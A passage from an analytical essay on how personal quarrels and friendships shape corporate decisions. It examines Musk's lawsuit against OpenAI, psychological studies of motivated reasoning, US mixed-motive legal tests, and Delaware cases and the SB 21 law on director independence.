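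- Altman and Brockman must hand their equity and other personal gains to the charity.
- The charity must also recover other improper gains, including Microsoft's.
- OpenAI must undo its conversion and become a nonprofit again.

In January, however, he had sought $79 billion to $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026), or roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times what he had donated. To calculate OpenAI's part of that sum, his expert multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share and credited 50 to 75 per cent of the result to Musk's contributions. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that this money would have come from the nonprofit and gone to Musk. The expert had agreed under oath that part of the nonprofit's interest "would transfer to Musk". It is hard to see how taking tens of billions of dollars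 from the nonprofit would protect it.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that returning assets to the charity had been the essence of the complaint from the outset. The original complaint gives this some support, since it included three claims on the nonprofit's behalf. The judge dismissed them because Musk had no legal right to sue for it. After that, a claim for himself may have been the only way Musk could seek money. But he could still have promised to give any award to the charity, and he waited until April to do so. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) noted that the new request would probably appeal more than the old one to jurors who knew he was the richest man in the world.

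The promise is therefore weak evidence of why he sued in 2024. It is some evidence that he wasn't simply after money, but most legal analysts expected him to lose, so he may have given up little by making it.

Musk's earlier conduct is a bigger problem for the view that he sued on principle. In 2017 he wanted to own and control a for-profit OpenAI. OpenAI says he raised no objection when it created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, and his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. He could consistently believe that for-profit AI labs are acceptable as long as nobody builds one out of a charity, which is a respectable principle but a narrower one than his public statements suggest.

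### Evidence of rivalry

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in his opening statement that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor", Time (2026) reported. Much of the detail behind the argument that rivalry drove the lawsuit comes from OpenAI's counterclaims, which are allegations by a company seeking damages.

According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 but did not announce it until July. In between, he supported a six-month pause on developing any AI more advanced than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4. His lawyer also demanded confidential OpenAI documents, presenting Musk as a concerned former donor and director without mentioning the new company. Musk's support for the pause is weak evidence of rivalry, because many people with no competing company supported it too. The request for documents is more suspicious if OpenAI describes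 it accurately, because a donor checking on a charity has no good reason to hide that he is building a competitor.

Winning his first lawsuit would also have helped Musk's own AI company, which competed with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, he argued that the alleged contract required it to publish its latest technology and barred it from licensing that technology to Microsoft. Someone who believed in open research might have asked for the same things, but Musk's company could have used what OpenAI published.

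The strongest evidence of rivalry is Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI. On 10 February, his lawyer sent the board an offer from xAI and a group of investors to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. The judge had heard Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring six days earlier and had not yet ruled. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days.

OpenAI called the bid a sham, saying that the letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005 per cent of the price. By OpenAI's account, he also suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. IMPO's *OpenAI Countersues Elon Musk in Dispute Over ChatGPT Maker's Business Ambitions* reports that OpenAI also claimed the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction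 novel by Iain Banks.

If the bid was serious, it would have transferred the charity's technology to a for-profit competitor and its backers. The charity would have received a great deal of cash, but the transfer is hard to reconcile with Musk's later demand that the same assets return to nonprofit control. If the bid was a tactic, he could have meant it to protect the nonprofit or to damage a competitor. According to an Axios headline that OpenAI cited, Musk's lawyers would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. OpenAI needed that plan to raise money, because recent investors could reclaim funds or avoid commitments if it kept its unusual structure.

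xAI also brought a separate lawsuit in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired its engineers and encouraged them to bring trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On 15 June she dismissed it permanently, saying it would be "futile" to continue, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

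xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July. Hours later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal expenses, arguing that the case "should never have been filed", as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported. Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets four days before that. Technology companies sue each other over departing staff without any history of friendship between their leaders, so the xAI case fits ordinary commercial rivalry and tells us little about Musk's feelings.

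### Evidence of grievance

Musk's public attacks on OpenAI began in earnest in 2023. That November, on the day OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, Musk shared a letter, purportedly from former employees, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit and manipulation. OpenAI says the letter was widely recognised as a hoax. Musk commented that the concerns seemed "worth investigating". He later described OpenAI on his social network, X, as "evil", "a total scam" and a "digital Frankenstein's monster". These insults show hostility but not its cause, since someone who believed OpenAI had robbed a charity might use the same words.

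A private message that Musk sent Brockman on 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection, is more revealing. Musk asked whether OpenAI was interested in a settlement. Gold reports that Brockman suggested both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", and added, "If you insist, so it will be." Musk's lawyer did not immediately respond to Gold's request for comment.

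OpenAI made the message public in a court filing, but the jury never saw it. Gold reports that the judge told OpenAI's lawyers they should have introduced it while Musk was testifying. The Next Web instead says it was kept from the jury because evidence of settlement talks was inadmissible. It also says Brockman had asked Musk to drop only the claims against individuals.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the message showed Musk's motive was "to attack a competitor and its principals". The message is better evidence of anger at two men than of a commercial plan. But Musk wrote it just after Brockman had turned down his approach, and people often threaten each other when negotiations fail. It may show how he felt that day more than why he had sued two years earlier. His willingness to settle doesn't disprove a principled motive either, because the terms he wanted are unknown and might have included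 changes to OpenAI's structure.

OpenAI, the defendant, has a public web page that attributes Musk's conduct to "jealousy, regret for walking away from OpenAI" and a wish to derail a competitor. The page is publicity rather than a finding, but some evidence fits its account. When Musk left in 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without dramatic changes at "0%", and its success proved him badly wrong. However, he publicly praised its work in 2021, when it was already doing well, which doesn't look like jealousy.

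Altman resented Musk too. He testified that he felt Musk "had abandoned us" and had not kept his promises, and that the continuing public attacks were "extremely painful", AP reported. Before the trial, he had worried that Musk would drop the case and OpenAI would not get to tell its side.

### Which motive mattered most?

Musk probably had all three motives, but they explain different parts of what he did. His sense that OpenAI had misused his donations predates xAI, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Disappointment with OpenAI's change of structure doesn't fully explain the lawsuit either, since Open Philanthropy had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, not much less than Musk gave, and did not join it. Musk may have received assurances that Open Philanthropy didn't, but he also had a competing company and a quarrel with OpenAI's leaders.

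Rivalry best explains the bid and the undisclosed interest behind the request for documents. The personal quarrel probably distorted how Musk conducted the lawsuit, but the evidence that it caused the lawsuit is weaker. If he had still been friends with Altman and Brockman, he might have objected to the restructuring and even gone to court over it. But he would have been less likely to demand that they lose their jobs, and he would hardly have threatened to make the country hate them.

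### Did the lawsuit change OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 differed from the version Musk first tried to block. In its April 2026 filing, OpenAI attributed the changes to negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the plans for more than a year. The changes included provisions confirming that the nonprofit remained in control. OpenAI says the attorneys general approved the deal, while the court said only that neither had objected.

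Musk's lawsuit had no comparable direct effect. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring, though she offered an early trial. Musk also wrote to both attorneys general, and OpenAI says he urged them to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets, which never took place. When OpenAI disclosed the final terms in September 2025, Musk did not ask the court to stop them, although he later called unwinding the deal his most fundamental demand. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his concern was with OpenAI's earlier restructurings, not this one.

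The attorneys general would probably have insisted on nonprofit control even if Musk had never sued. They had the legal power to challenge the plan, and other critics were pressing them to use it. Musk may still have strengthened their position. The pending trial gave OpenAI a reason to choose a structure it could defend in court, and his bid put a public price on the nonprofit's assets that regulators could compare with OpenAI's offer. The trial did not show whether either of these mattered, because the judge barred witnesses from describing the negotiations in detail. The attorneys general's correspondence with OpenAI would show this.

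### What did the lawsuit cost OpenAI?

The bid took up some of the board's time even though the directors considered it a feint. OpenAI says they held a formal discussion, commissioned legal and financial analyses and sought briefings from senior employees. At trial, the parties then had up to 56 hours in total to present their cases, and Altman and Brockman had to testify. OpenAI claimed in 2025 that Musk's campaign had forced it to divert money and staff at every stage, but it was seeking damages and so had an incentive to emphasize the burden.

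The lawsuit doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI from doing anything important. The company completed its restructuring while the case was pending. It filed paperwork for a possible stock market listing within weeks of the verdict, so the trial may have delayed the listing, although OpenAI could have chosen that date for other reasons.

The lawsuit's clearest effect was on what the public knows. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to publish the exhibits admitted each day by 3 p.m. that day. In one round of pretrial motions, the judge also rejected most of the parties' requests to keep documents secret. The court broadcast live audio from 4 May, according to its *Musk v. Altman trial*. Musk had finished his first-week testimony by then, but listeners could hear Brockman and Altman.

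Without the lawsuit, the public would probably never have seen Brockman's notes or Sutskever's sworn account of the 2023 dismissal.

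## Why is a personal motive so hard to separate from an institutional one?

A director who catches the chief executive lying learns something important about how he runs the company, and she is also likely to be angry with him. If she then votes to dismiss him, she has both an institutional motive, meaning a reason anyone in her position would have, and a personal one. Both motives come from the same event, so evidence for one is usually evidence for the other.

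### When either reason would have been enough

Distrust of a leader is both a feeling and a sound reason to remove him. Suppose a director votes to dismiss a leader who has lied. She would have done so even if she had liked him, but she now dislikes him so much that she would also have done so if he had not lied. Her vote is overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes and either would have been enough.

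In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court sex discrimination case, Justice Brennan illustrated the problem with two forces that push an object, each strong enough to move it alone. The object would have moved with only one of them, so neither seems to be the cause of the movement. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that nothing moved the object.

The director would have voted the same way if she hadn't disliked the chief executive, so her dislike didn't distort the vote. But she would also have voted against an honest chief executive she disliked as much, so her good decision was partly luck.

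It is sometimes unclear what it would mean for a director to make the same decision without her dislike of the chief executive. If she has hated him since their divorce, we can imagine the same director, with the same information, who was never married to him. If she came to hate him because he lied, we can remove the hatred only by removing the lies, which changes her information, or by imagining someone who discovers them and feels nothing. Claims that personal feelings distorted a decision are therefore easiest to assess when the relationship or quarrel began outside work, but many of the quarrels at AI companies began at work.

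Personal and institutional motives are harder to separate when a group makes the decision. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, writes that the complications "grow geometrically" when courts look for an organisation's motives. One director's grudge can't change a seven-to-one vote unless that director persuades others, but it can change a vote that has to be unanimous. Suppose, with invented figures, that four directors must all agree to a dismissal, and that each would have an 80 per cent chance of voting the same way without any grievance. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four would still agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Each director could truthfully say "I would probably have done the same", although the dismissal would probably have failed. Because directors influence one another, the actual probability would be higher than 41 per cent,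 but it could not exceed 80 per cent.

### How people come to believe their own reasons

Asking people about their motives is of limited help, even if they answer honestly, because people tend to talk themselves into conclusions that suit them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied this at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against each motion. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do any research. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain statements were to be true, and offered prizes for accuracy. In a debate on free movement within the European Union, for example, they asked whether more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages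 for the UK, which would help one side's case if true.

The 473 debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their side. They also became more confident that other teams arguing the same side would win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a debater whose side is helped by a fact would believe it more firmly than a debater whose side is hurt by it about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if sides had no effect.

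Neither an hour of hearing the other side nor raising the prize from €5 to €50 removed the bias. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, though not about the strength of their side. But the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies, so laboratory results may overstate how much people deceive themselves.

These debaters had no quarrel with their opponents and had held their positions for only minutes. A founder who has spent months telling colleagues that a rival can't be trusted has had far more practice arguing that position, though the study doesn't show how much difference that makes. A bias of this size would matter mostly in close decisions, where a slightly more favourable reading of the facts could change the result.

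Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found a way to reduce a similar bias. They gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a road accident, made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked both to predict what a judge had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were $21,783 higher than the defendants'. When the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

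Warning people about the bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier experiments. Participants expected it to affect their opponents but thought they themselves were immune. A director's assurance that she set her feelings aside may therefore be sincere and still be weak evidence that she did. A note she wrote before the vote, setting out the best case for keeping the chief executive, would be better evidence.

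### Why outsiders blame personalities

Observers tend to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Someone who arrived late at one of those debates and missed the random draw would probably assume that the speakers meant what they said.

A shouting match is easier to remember and describe than a dull budget shortage that lasts for years, and a reporter can learn about it from one talkative witness. Hindsight also distorts accounts, because people who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was predictable. After two founders separate, their sharp emails look like steps towards the break, although many founders send such emails and stay together.

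One way to separate personal from institutional motives is to look at what other people did in the same circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic both became public benefit corporations with outside investors, although their leaders had fallen out. The cost of computing explains that similarity better than anyone's temperament. But this comparison can also lead us to underestimate personal motives. A shortage of money may force a company to find investors without determining which ones it chooses or who runs the company afterwards, and friendship and dislike can most easily affect those choices.

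### The but-for and mixed-motive tests

Courts often have to judge decisions made with both a good and a bad motive. Under the but-for test, they ask whether the decision would have been the same without the bad motive. Under the mixed-motive test, in its strict form, they ask only whether the bad motive was one of the real reasons.

In 1971 a school board in Ohio decided not to renew the contract of a teacher named Doyle. He had argued with cafeteria staff, sworn at pupils and made an obscene gesture to two girls. He had also called a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and the Constitution protected that call as free speech. The superintendent gave the gesture and the call as reasons for the decision. A trial judge ordered the board to reinstate Doyle because the call had played a substantial part in it.

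The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). The justices agreed that Doyle had to show the call was a motivating factor, and that he had done so. But the board could still win if it showed that it would probably have dropped him anyway. Otherwise, a teacher with a poor record could make his job safer by saying something controversial just before the board met. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the board had shown this.

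The same argument applies to quarrels. If even a slight grudge made a dismissal illegitimate, a failing chief executive could protect himself by quarrelling with every director.

Ann Hopkins, the plaintiff in the 1989 case, was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. She had played a key part in winning a $25 million government contract. Partners had a genuine complaint about how harshly she treated staff, but some also objected to her manner because she was a woman. One advised "a course at charm school". The firm postponed its decision for a year, and her office later refused to propose her again.

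Brennan, in an opinion that three other justices joined, used the same two questions as the Doyle case and explained why their answers can differ. The first is whether Hopkins's sex played a part, which depends on the reasons the firm would have given at the time if it had been asked and had answered truthfully. The second is whether her sex made a difference, which depends on what the firm would have done if her sex had played no part. A motive can therefore be present even if the result would have been the same without it.

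Brennan added that showing a decision "would have been justified" doesn't show that the employer would have made it. A board might dismiss an executive out of spite and discover a month later that he had falsified the accounts. The fraud would justify the dismissal, but the directors didn't know about it when they voted, so they still acted out of spite. Companies often defend a decision by listing good reasons for it. Those reasons matter here only if the people who decided had them in mind and would have acted on them alone.

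The justices disagreed about what evidence an employer should need. Justice White thought believable testimony from the employer could be enough, while Justice Brennan expected some objective evidence in most cases. The experiments on motivated reasoning support Brennan, because a witness can be believable and sincere but wrong.

Congress later made the test for discrimination stricter for employers. Under the U.S. Code (2011), an employer breaks the law if sex or race was a motivating factor, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". But in 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the but-for test to claims that an employer punished an employee for complaining about discrimination. A worker who brings both claims over the same dismissal therefore faces a different test for each.

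Verstein finds that nearly all areas of American law use one of four tests for mixed motives. These tests can give different results even when nobody disputes the facts. In an invented example, a chief executive ends a contract with a supplier whose owner left her company after a bitter row. He has doubled his prices, and she has always dropped suppliers who doubled theirs. But she admits to a friend that revenge was her main reason.

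| Test | Question | Answer | Does the decision pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any motive | Was the grudge one of her reasons? | Yes | No |
| Primary motive | Was it her main reason? | Yes | No |
| But-for motive | Would she have kept the supplier without it? | No | Yes |
| Sole motive | Was it her only reason? | No | Yes |

The but-for test is the right way to decide whether a quarrel changed what a company did, and the definition of distortion is a version of it. The any-motive test is much easier to apply, since one diary entry can settle it, but almost everyone at a small company has strong feelings about somebody, so many decisions could meet it. The any-motive test is most useful for showing who owes an explanation. Outsiders can sometimes prove that a grudge played a part, but the people who made the decision are better placed to show what they would have done without it. If they offer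 no evidence, a court still has to rule for one side, while a historian can leave the question open.

### What reaches the public record

The lawsuits that reveal private motives are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Babcock and colleagues cite estimates from the 1990s that only about 5 per cent of disputes entering the American court system reached trial. Those are probably the ones in which the two sides disagree most. In their experiment, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $41,800 in pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 in pairs that settled. People who testify against each other may therefore have more one-sided views than most people in a dispute.

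Lawyers then choose the exhibits. A lawyer who searches years of messages for malice will usually find some, and the opposing lawyer will find affection or principle in the same messages, as both sides did with Brockman's notes. Both lawyers may be acting in good faith. Stark and Milyavsky cite research finding that lawyers and law students are, on average, overconfident and self-serving in their judgements when they represent one side.

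Witnesses often testify years later, when their memories may have changed as Leggatt described. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study of managers whose inaccurate memories of feedback on their past performance kept them overconfident. A founder's memory of who behaved badly could change in the same way.

We know least about companies whose founders never sue each other, because few of their private papers become public. Two founders could quarrel as bitterly as Musk and Altman, settle in private and seem to have got along. Sound decisions are also less likely than disputed ones to end in court. So we know something about how often quarrels accompany suspicious decisions but very little about how often they accompany good ones, and without the second figure nobody can calculate how much a quarrel should count as evidence.

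### How much should a quarrel change one's mind?

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 200 decisions are distorted and the other 100 are sound. A quarrel appears in 90 of the distorted decisions and 60 of the sound ones. Of the 150 decisions with a quarrel, 90 are distorted, so finding a quarrel raises the probability of distortion only from 50 to 60 per cent.

Now suppose that the people involved skipped a normal check, such as an outside valuation, in 40 per cent of the distorted decisions and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Of the 90 distorted decisions with a quarrel, 36 also have a skipped check. Of the 60 sound ones, only 6 do. Finding both signs raises the probability to 36 out of 42, or about 86 per cent. The same calculation in odds is:

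1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 6, or six to one in favour of distortion

The quarrel multiplies the odds of distortion by 1.5, and the skipped check multiplies them by 4. Quarrels are much more common than skipped checks in distorted decisions, but they are weaker evidence because they are also common in sound ones.

The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent within each group, so that people who quarrel are no more likely than others to skip checks. But distrust may lead people to keep even a sound decision secret and skip checks. If all ten sound decisions with a skipped check also involved a quarrel, the probability would fall from 86 to 78 per cent.

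The starting probability matters more. If only one decision in ten is distorted, finding both signs raises the probability that a given decision was distorted to 40 per cent. The missing evidence from companies that nobody sued also matters. If quarrels accompany 85 per cent of sound decisions instead of 60 per cent, finding a quarrel raises a 50 per cent probability of distortion to only 51 per cent.

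In the original example, the absence of a quarrel would be more informative than its presence. Of the 50 decisions without a quarrel, 10 are distorted and 40 are sound, so ruling out a quarrel would lower the probability of distortion from 50 to 20 per cent. But outsiders can rarely rule one out, because they may not have seen the messages.

### Which signs are the most informative?

The best signs of a personal motive are those that would be rare if the decision were sound. Unequal treatment of similar cases is especially useful evidence, because the second case shows roughly what would have happened without the tie or quarrel. If a company lets two executives advise outside start-ups but dismisses a third, whom the chief executive dislikes, for doing the same, the official reason looks weak. The Ohio school board dropped nine other teachers at the same time as Doyle. If their records were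 no worse than his, he would probably have lost his job even without the radio call. But cases are seldom identical. Price Waterhouse had promoted men who lacked interpersonal skills, but the trial judge found that they had other strengths that Hopkins didn't.

Skipping a check is also some evidence of a personal motive if the company usually makes that check. A young company with few procedures may skip checks for friends, enemies and strangers. People can also skip a check for an innocent reason, such as a deadline or a fear of leaks. Sutskever's failure to check claims with the people he named would be stronger evidence of a personal motive if he had normally checked such claims about colleagues he liked.

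Greed is a less likely explanation when people act against their own financial interest. A founder who pays twice the market price to avoid buying from a former friend isn't doing it for the money. She may be acting on a grudge or on principle, since people make sacrifices for both. To tell which, an outsider could compare how she treats friends and enemies. If she rejects a profitable deal with an enemy on safety grounds, then accepts the same deal with the same risks from a friend, neither money nor safety explains the difference.

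## What do courts and company rules do about personal ties, and do the rules work?

Judges ask whether a director's friendship is close enough to raise a reasonable doubt about the director's impartiality, and the answer often depends on which side has the burden of proof. They rarely try to work out how the director would have voted without the friendship. Delaware's courts matter most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Tesla was one until 2024.

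The issue usually arises in a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, often against its executives. The board normally decides whether a company sues. To go ahead without asking the directors, a shareholder must give specific facts that cast doubt on whether enough of them could decide impartially.

### How close is too close?

In January 2001 Larry Ellison, chief executive of the software company Oracle, sold shares for more than $894 million. On 1 March Oracle announced disappointing results, and its share price fell 21 per cent in a day. Shareholders accused Ellison and three other directors of trading on inside information. Oracle asked two directors who had joined after the sales to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the directors concluded in a 1,110-page report that Oracle should not pursue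 the claims.

Both were professors at Stanford University. The trial court's ruling on their report, *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (Strine, 2003), describes the accused's own close ties to Stanford. One of the accused was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the two as a doctoral student. Another had given nearly $600,000 to parts of the university with which one of the two was closely affiliated. Ellison had donated millions and had discussed paying for a $170 million scholarship programme.

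The professors had tenure and no fundraising duties, so none of the accused could threaten their jobs. Judge Strine agreed that nobody dominated them, but he thought this was the wrong test. He wrote that it would let a rich and strong-willed director investigate his own brother. People also act out of love, friendship and collegiality, and any professor would have found it hard to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of committing a crime. The professors had to prove their independence, and they failed. Their report had also left out many of the Stanford ties, which the shareholders' lawyers discovered only by questioning witnesses and obtaining documents.

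The professors' recommendation turned out to be sound, at least for the two top executives. In 2004 the trial court ruled for Ellison and Oracle's finance chief without a trial. Its later opinion, *In Re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, held that they could be liable only if inside information was at least part of their reason for selling. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2005, according to JURIST's *Oracle top executives cleared of insider trading charges* (2005). A court took the professors' conflict of interest seriously, but there is no sign that it distorted their conclusion.

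The Delaware Supreme Court was less suspicious of friendship in a case about Martha Stewart, who controlled 94 per cent of the votes in her media company. A shareholder, Monica Beam, sued over Stewart's allegedly illegal sale of shares in another company. Two of the six directors, including Stewart, were not independent, so Beam had to cast doubt on the independence of only one more. She pointed to Darla Moore, a long-standing friend of Stewart's. They had attended the same wedding reception, a magazine had written about their friendship, and Moore had replaced another friend on the board.

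In *Beam v. Stewart* (Veasey, 2004), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit that questioned a director's independence because of a friendship. The trial judge had called the question close, but the Supreme Court disagreed. A shareholder has to show that the director would be more willing to risk her reputation than the friendship. Moving in the same social circles, or even being called a close friend, isn't enough.

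Moore's friendship with Stewart sounds closer than some of the Stanford ties, but the court presumed that Moore was independent, while the Oracle professors had to prove that they were. Unlike Beam, the Oracle shareholders could also demand documents first. Veasey acknowledged that these procedural differences might decide a case. He suggested that Beam should have used her right to inspect company records before suing, because the records might have revealed cronyism in the choice of directors.

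The third case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder accused executives of ignoring contamination. To sue without the board's consent, he had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of its 15 votes, and the trial judge found that he had done so for only seven votes.

The eighth vote depended on W.J. Rankin. According to the complaint, chief executive Paul Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981 and promoted him to finance chief five years later. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. The trial judge still thought Rankin was independent, partly because he had once voted against Paul Kruse on whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman.

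The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Strine (2019), by then chief justice, reasoned in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that suing someone is much harder than voting against him. Rankin's "debt of gratitude and friendship" to the family was enough for the case to continue. The court was assuming that the complaint was true, so it did not find that Rankin had actually favoured anyone. His earlier vote is still a useful warning for AI companies, because an OpenAI director who opposed Altman over a supply contract might be unable to judge fairly whether Altman had lied.

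### Musk and Tesla's directors

In 2018 Tesla's board approved a pay plan for Musk worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the typical plan at similar companies. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024) cancelled it after a five-day trial. Her findings about the directors' ties to Musk are more detailed than any court's findings about the board of an AI lab. They also carry more weight than the allegations in the Blue Bell case because she heard the witnesses.

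Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the board's pay committee, had known Musk for 15 years. Another member, Antonio Gracias, had done business with Musk for more than 20 years and regularly took holidays with Musk's family. Tesla's top lawyer, a main go-between in the talks, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Ehrenpreis testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things". The committee did not compare the plan with pay at similar companies, and it worked from Musk's proposed terms until he lowered his request. McCormick found that Tesla had inaccurately told shareholders that key directors were independent.

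The defendants replied that the board and its committee had met ten times over nine months and that Musk had made concessions. They also argued that the plan was a bargain because he would gain about 6 per cent of Tesla only if its value rose by $600 billion. McCormick answered that Musk already owned 21.9 per cent and did not intend to leave, so the directors should have asked whether he needed the plan.

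This looks like distortion, but the judge did not have to decide what a less friendly board would have paid. She held that Musk controlled Tesla in this transaction, so the defendants had to prove that the plan was fair. The best evidence for the defendants came in June 2024, when Tesla's shareholders approved the plan a second time, after her ruling had made the friendships public. The shareholders may have thought the plan fair, or they may have feared losing Musk. They also knew by then that Tesla had met all the plan's targets, which nobody could be sure would happen in 2018.

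The Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan on 19 December 2025. It held only that cancelling the whole plan was the wrong remedy, and did not decide whether the plan was fair, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). O’Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, quotes the justices as having "varying views on the liability determination". The court therefore neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's findings about the friendships, which remain on the record.

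### What SB 21 changed

Delaware's legislature changed the rules in March 2025 with a law known as SB 21. It was responding to several controversial court decisions, according to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*. Companies had also threatened to leave the state, and Tesla had already moved its legal home to Texas. Sherman and Neely (2025) say in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* that McCormick's ruling contributed to that movement.

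SB 21 protects many deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from legal challenge if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve them. Buying out the other shareholders generally requires both. The law also makes directors' personal ties harder to challenge in several ways:

- If a listed company's board has judged a director independent under stock exchange rules, courts must presume that she is disinterested unless a shareholder produces "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary.
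- The fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not, by itself, evidence of bias.
- A shareholder with less than half the votes, and no right to choose most of the board, counts as controlling only if he has at least a third of the votes and real power over management.
- Shareholders who ask for company records will usually receive formal board papers and the directors' independence questionnaires, but not emails or texts.

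A friendship can still disqualify a director, because the law's definition of a material relationship isn't limited to money and family. But the new presumption relies on stock exchange rules, which concentrate on money and family, and Hwang and Kim found that kind of definition too narrow. The provision about nominations is also hard to reconcile with Coles and colleagues' findings about directors who joined under the sitting chief executive. Private messages are often the only evidence of how close two people are.

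With 21.9 per cent of Tesla, Musk would not have counted as a controlling shareholder under the new definition, but his pay plan might still have been struck down. Before SB 21, Oxford Law Blogs (2024) pointed out that McCormick had found most of the board too close to Musk, whether or not he was a controller. Under the new law, the committee that approved his pay would still have needed disinterested members, though a shareholder would have found it harder to prove that they weren't disinterested.

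A shareholder in the energy company Clearway challenged SB 21 after Clearway bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law, ruling that the legislature had not unlawfully reduced the trial court's powers and could apply the new rules to past deals (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). Suits already pending on 17 February 2025 are exempt (Mondaq, *SB 21 Survives*). Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) calls the new protections "common-sense", but the law firm advises companies and boards. The ruling does not settle whether the law will let more biased decisions through.

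### The dispute over xAI

The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other Tesla shareholders filed another derivative suit over Musk's founding of xAI while he ran Tesla. They filed it in Delaware in June 2024, on the day Tesla's shareholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas. They allege that Musk took an opportunity that belonged to Tesla, which he had promoted as an AI company, and that xAI hired Tesla's AI staff and received Nvidia chips meant for Tesla. They also accuse the directors of failing to stop him. Musk had said publicly that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips at the time, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

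The main allegation against Musk is that he had a financial conflict of interest, because he owned much more of xAI than of Tesla. Personal ties matter to the claim against the directors. A board willing to challenge Musk could have asked him to build xAI inside Tesla or to pay Tesla for what it lost. McCormick's findings about two of the directors make it more plausible that friendship discouraged them from challenging him, but those findings concern a pay decision made six years earlier. Because the suit was pending before the cut-off date, the older, stricter law should apply to it.

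McCormick later stepped aside from three pending cases involving Musk and Tesla's board, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, Musk, and the Delaware Courts*. Musk's lawyers had accused her of bias over a LinkedIn post celebrating his defeat in another trial. She denied being biased but said the media attention could harm the administration of justice. Few directors recuse themselves on that basis, since they usually argue they should stay if they believe they can be fair.

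Tesla's shareholders would now find it harder to bring a similar suit. Texas lets companies set a minimum shareholding for derivative suits, and in 2025 Tesla set it at 3 per cent. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of shares, which few investors other than Musk and the largest funds could assemble. In January 2026 Tesla said it would invest about $2 billion in xAI, a deal with its chief executive on both sides. A small shareholder who doubted that Tesla's directors could judge the deal independently would have had little chance of challenging them in court.

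### Who can challenge a nonprofit's directors?

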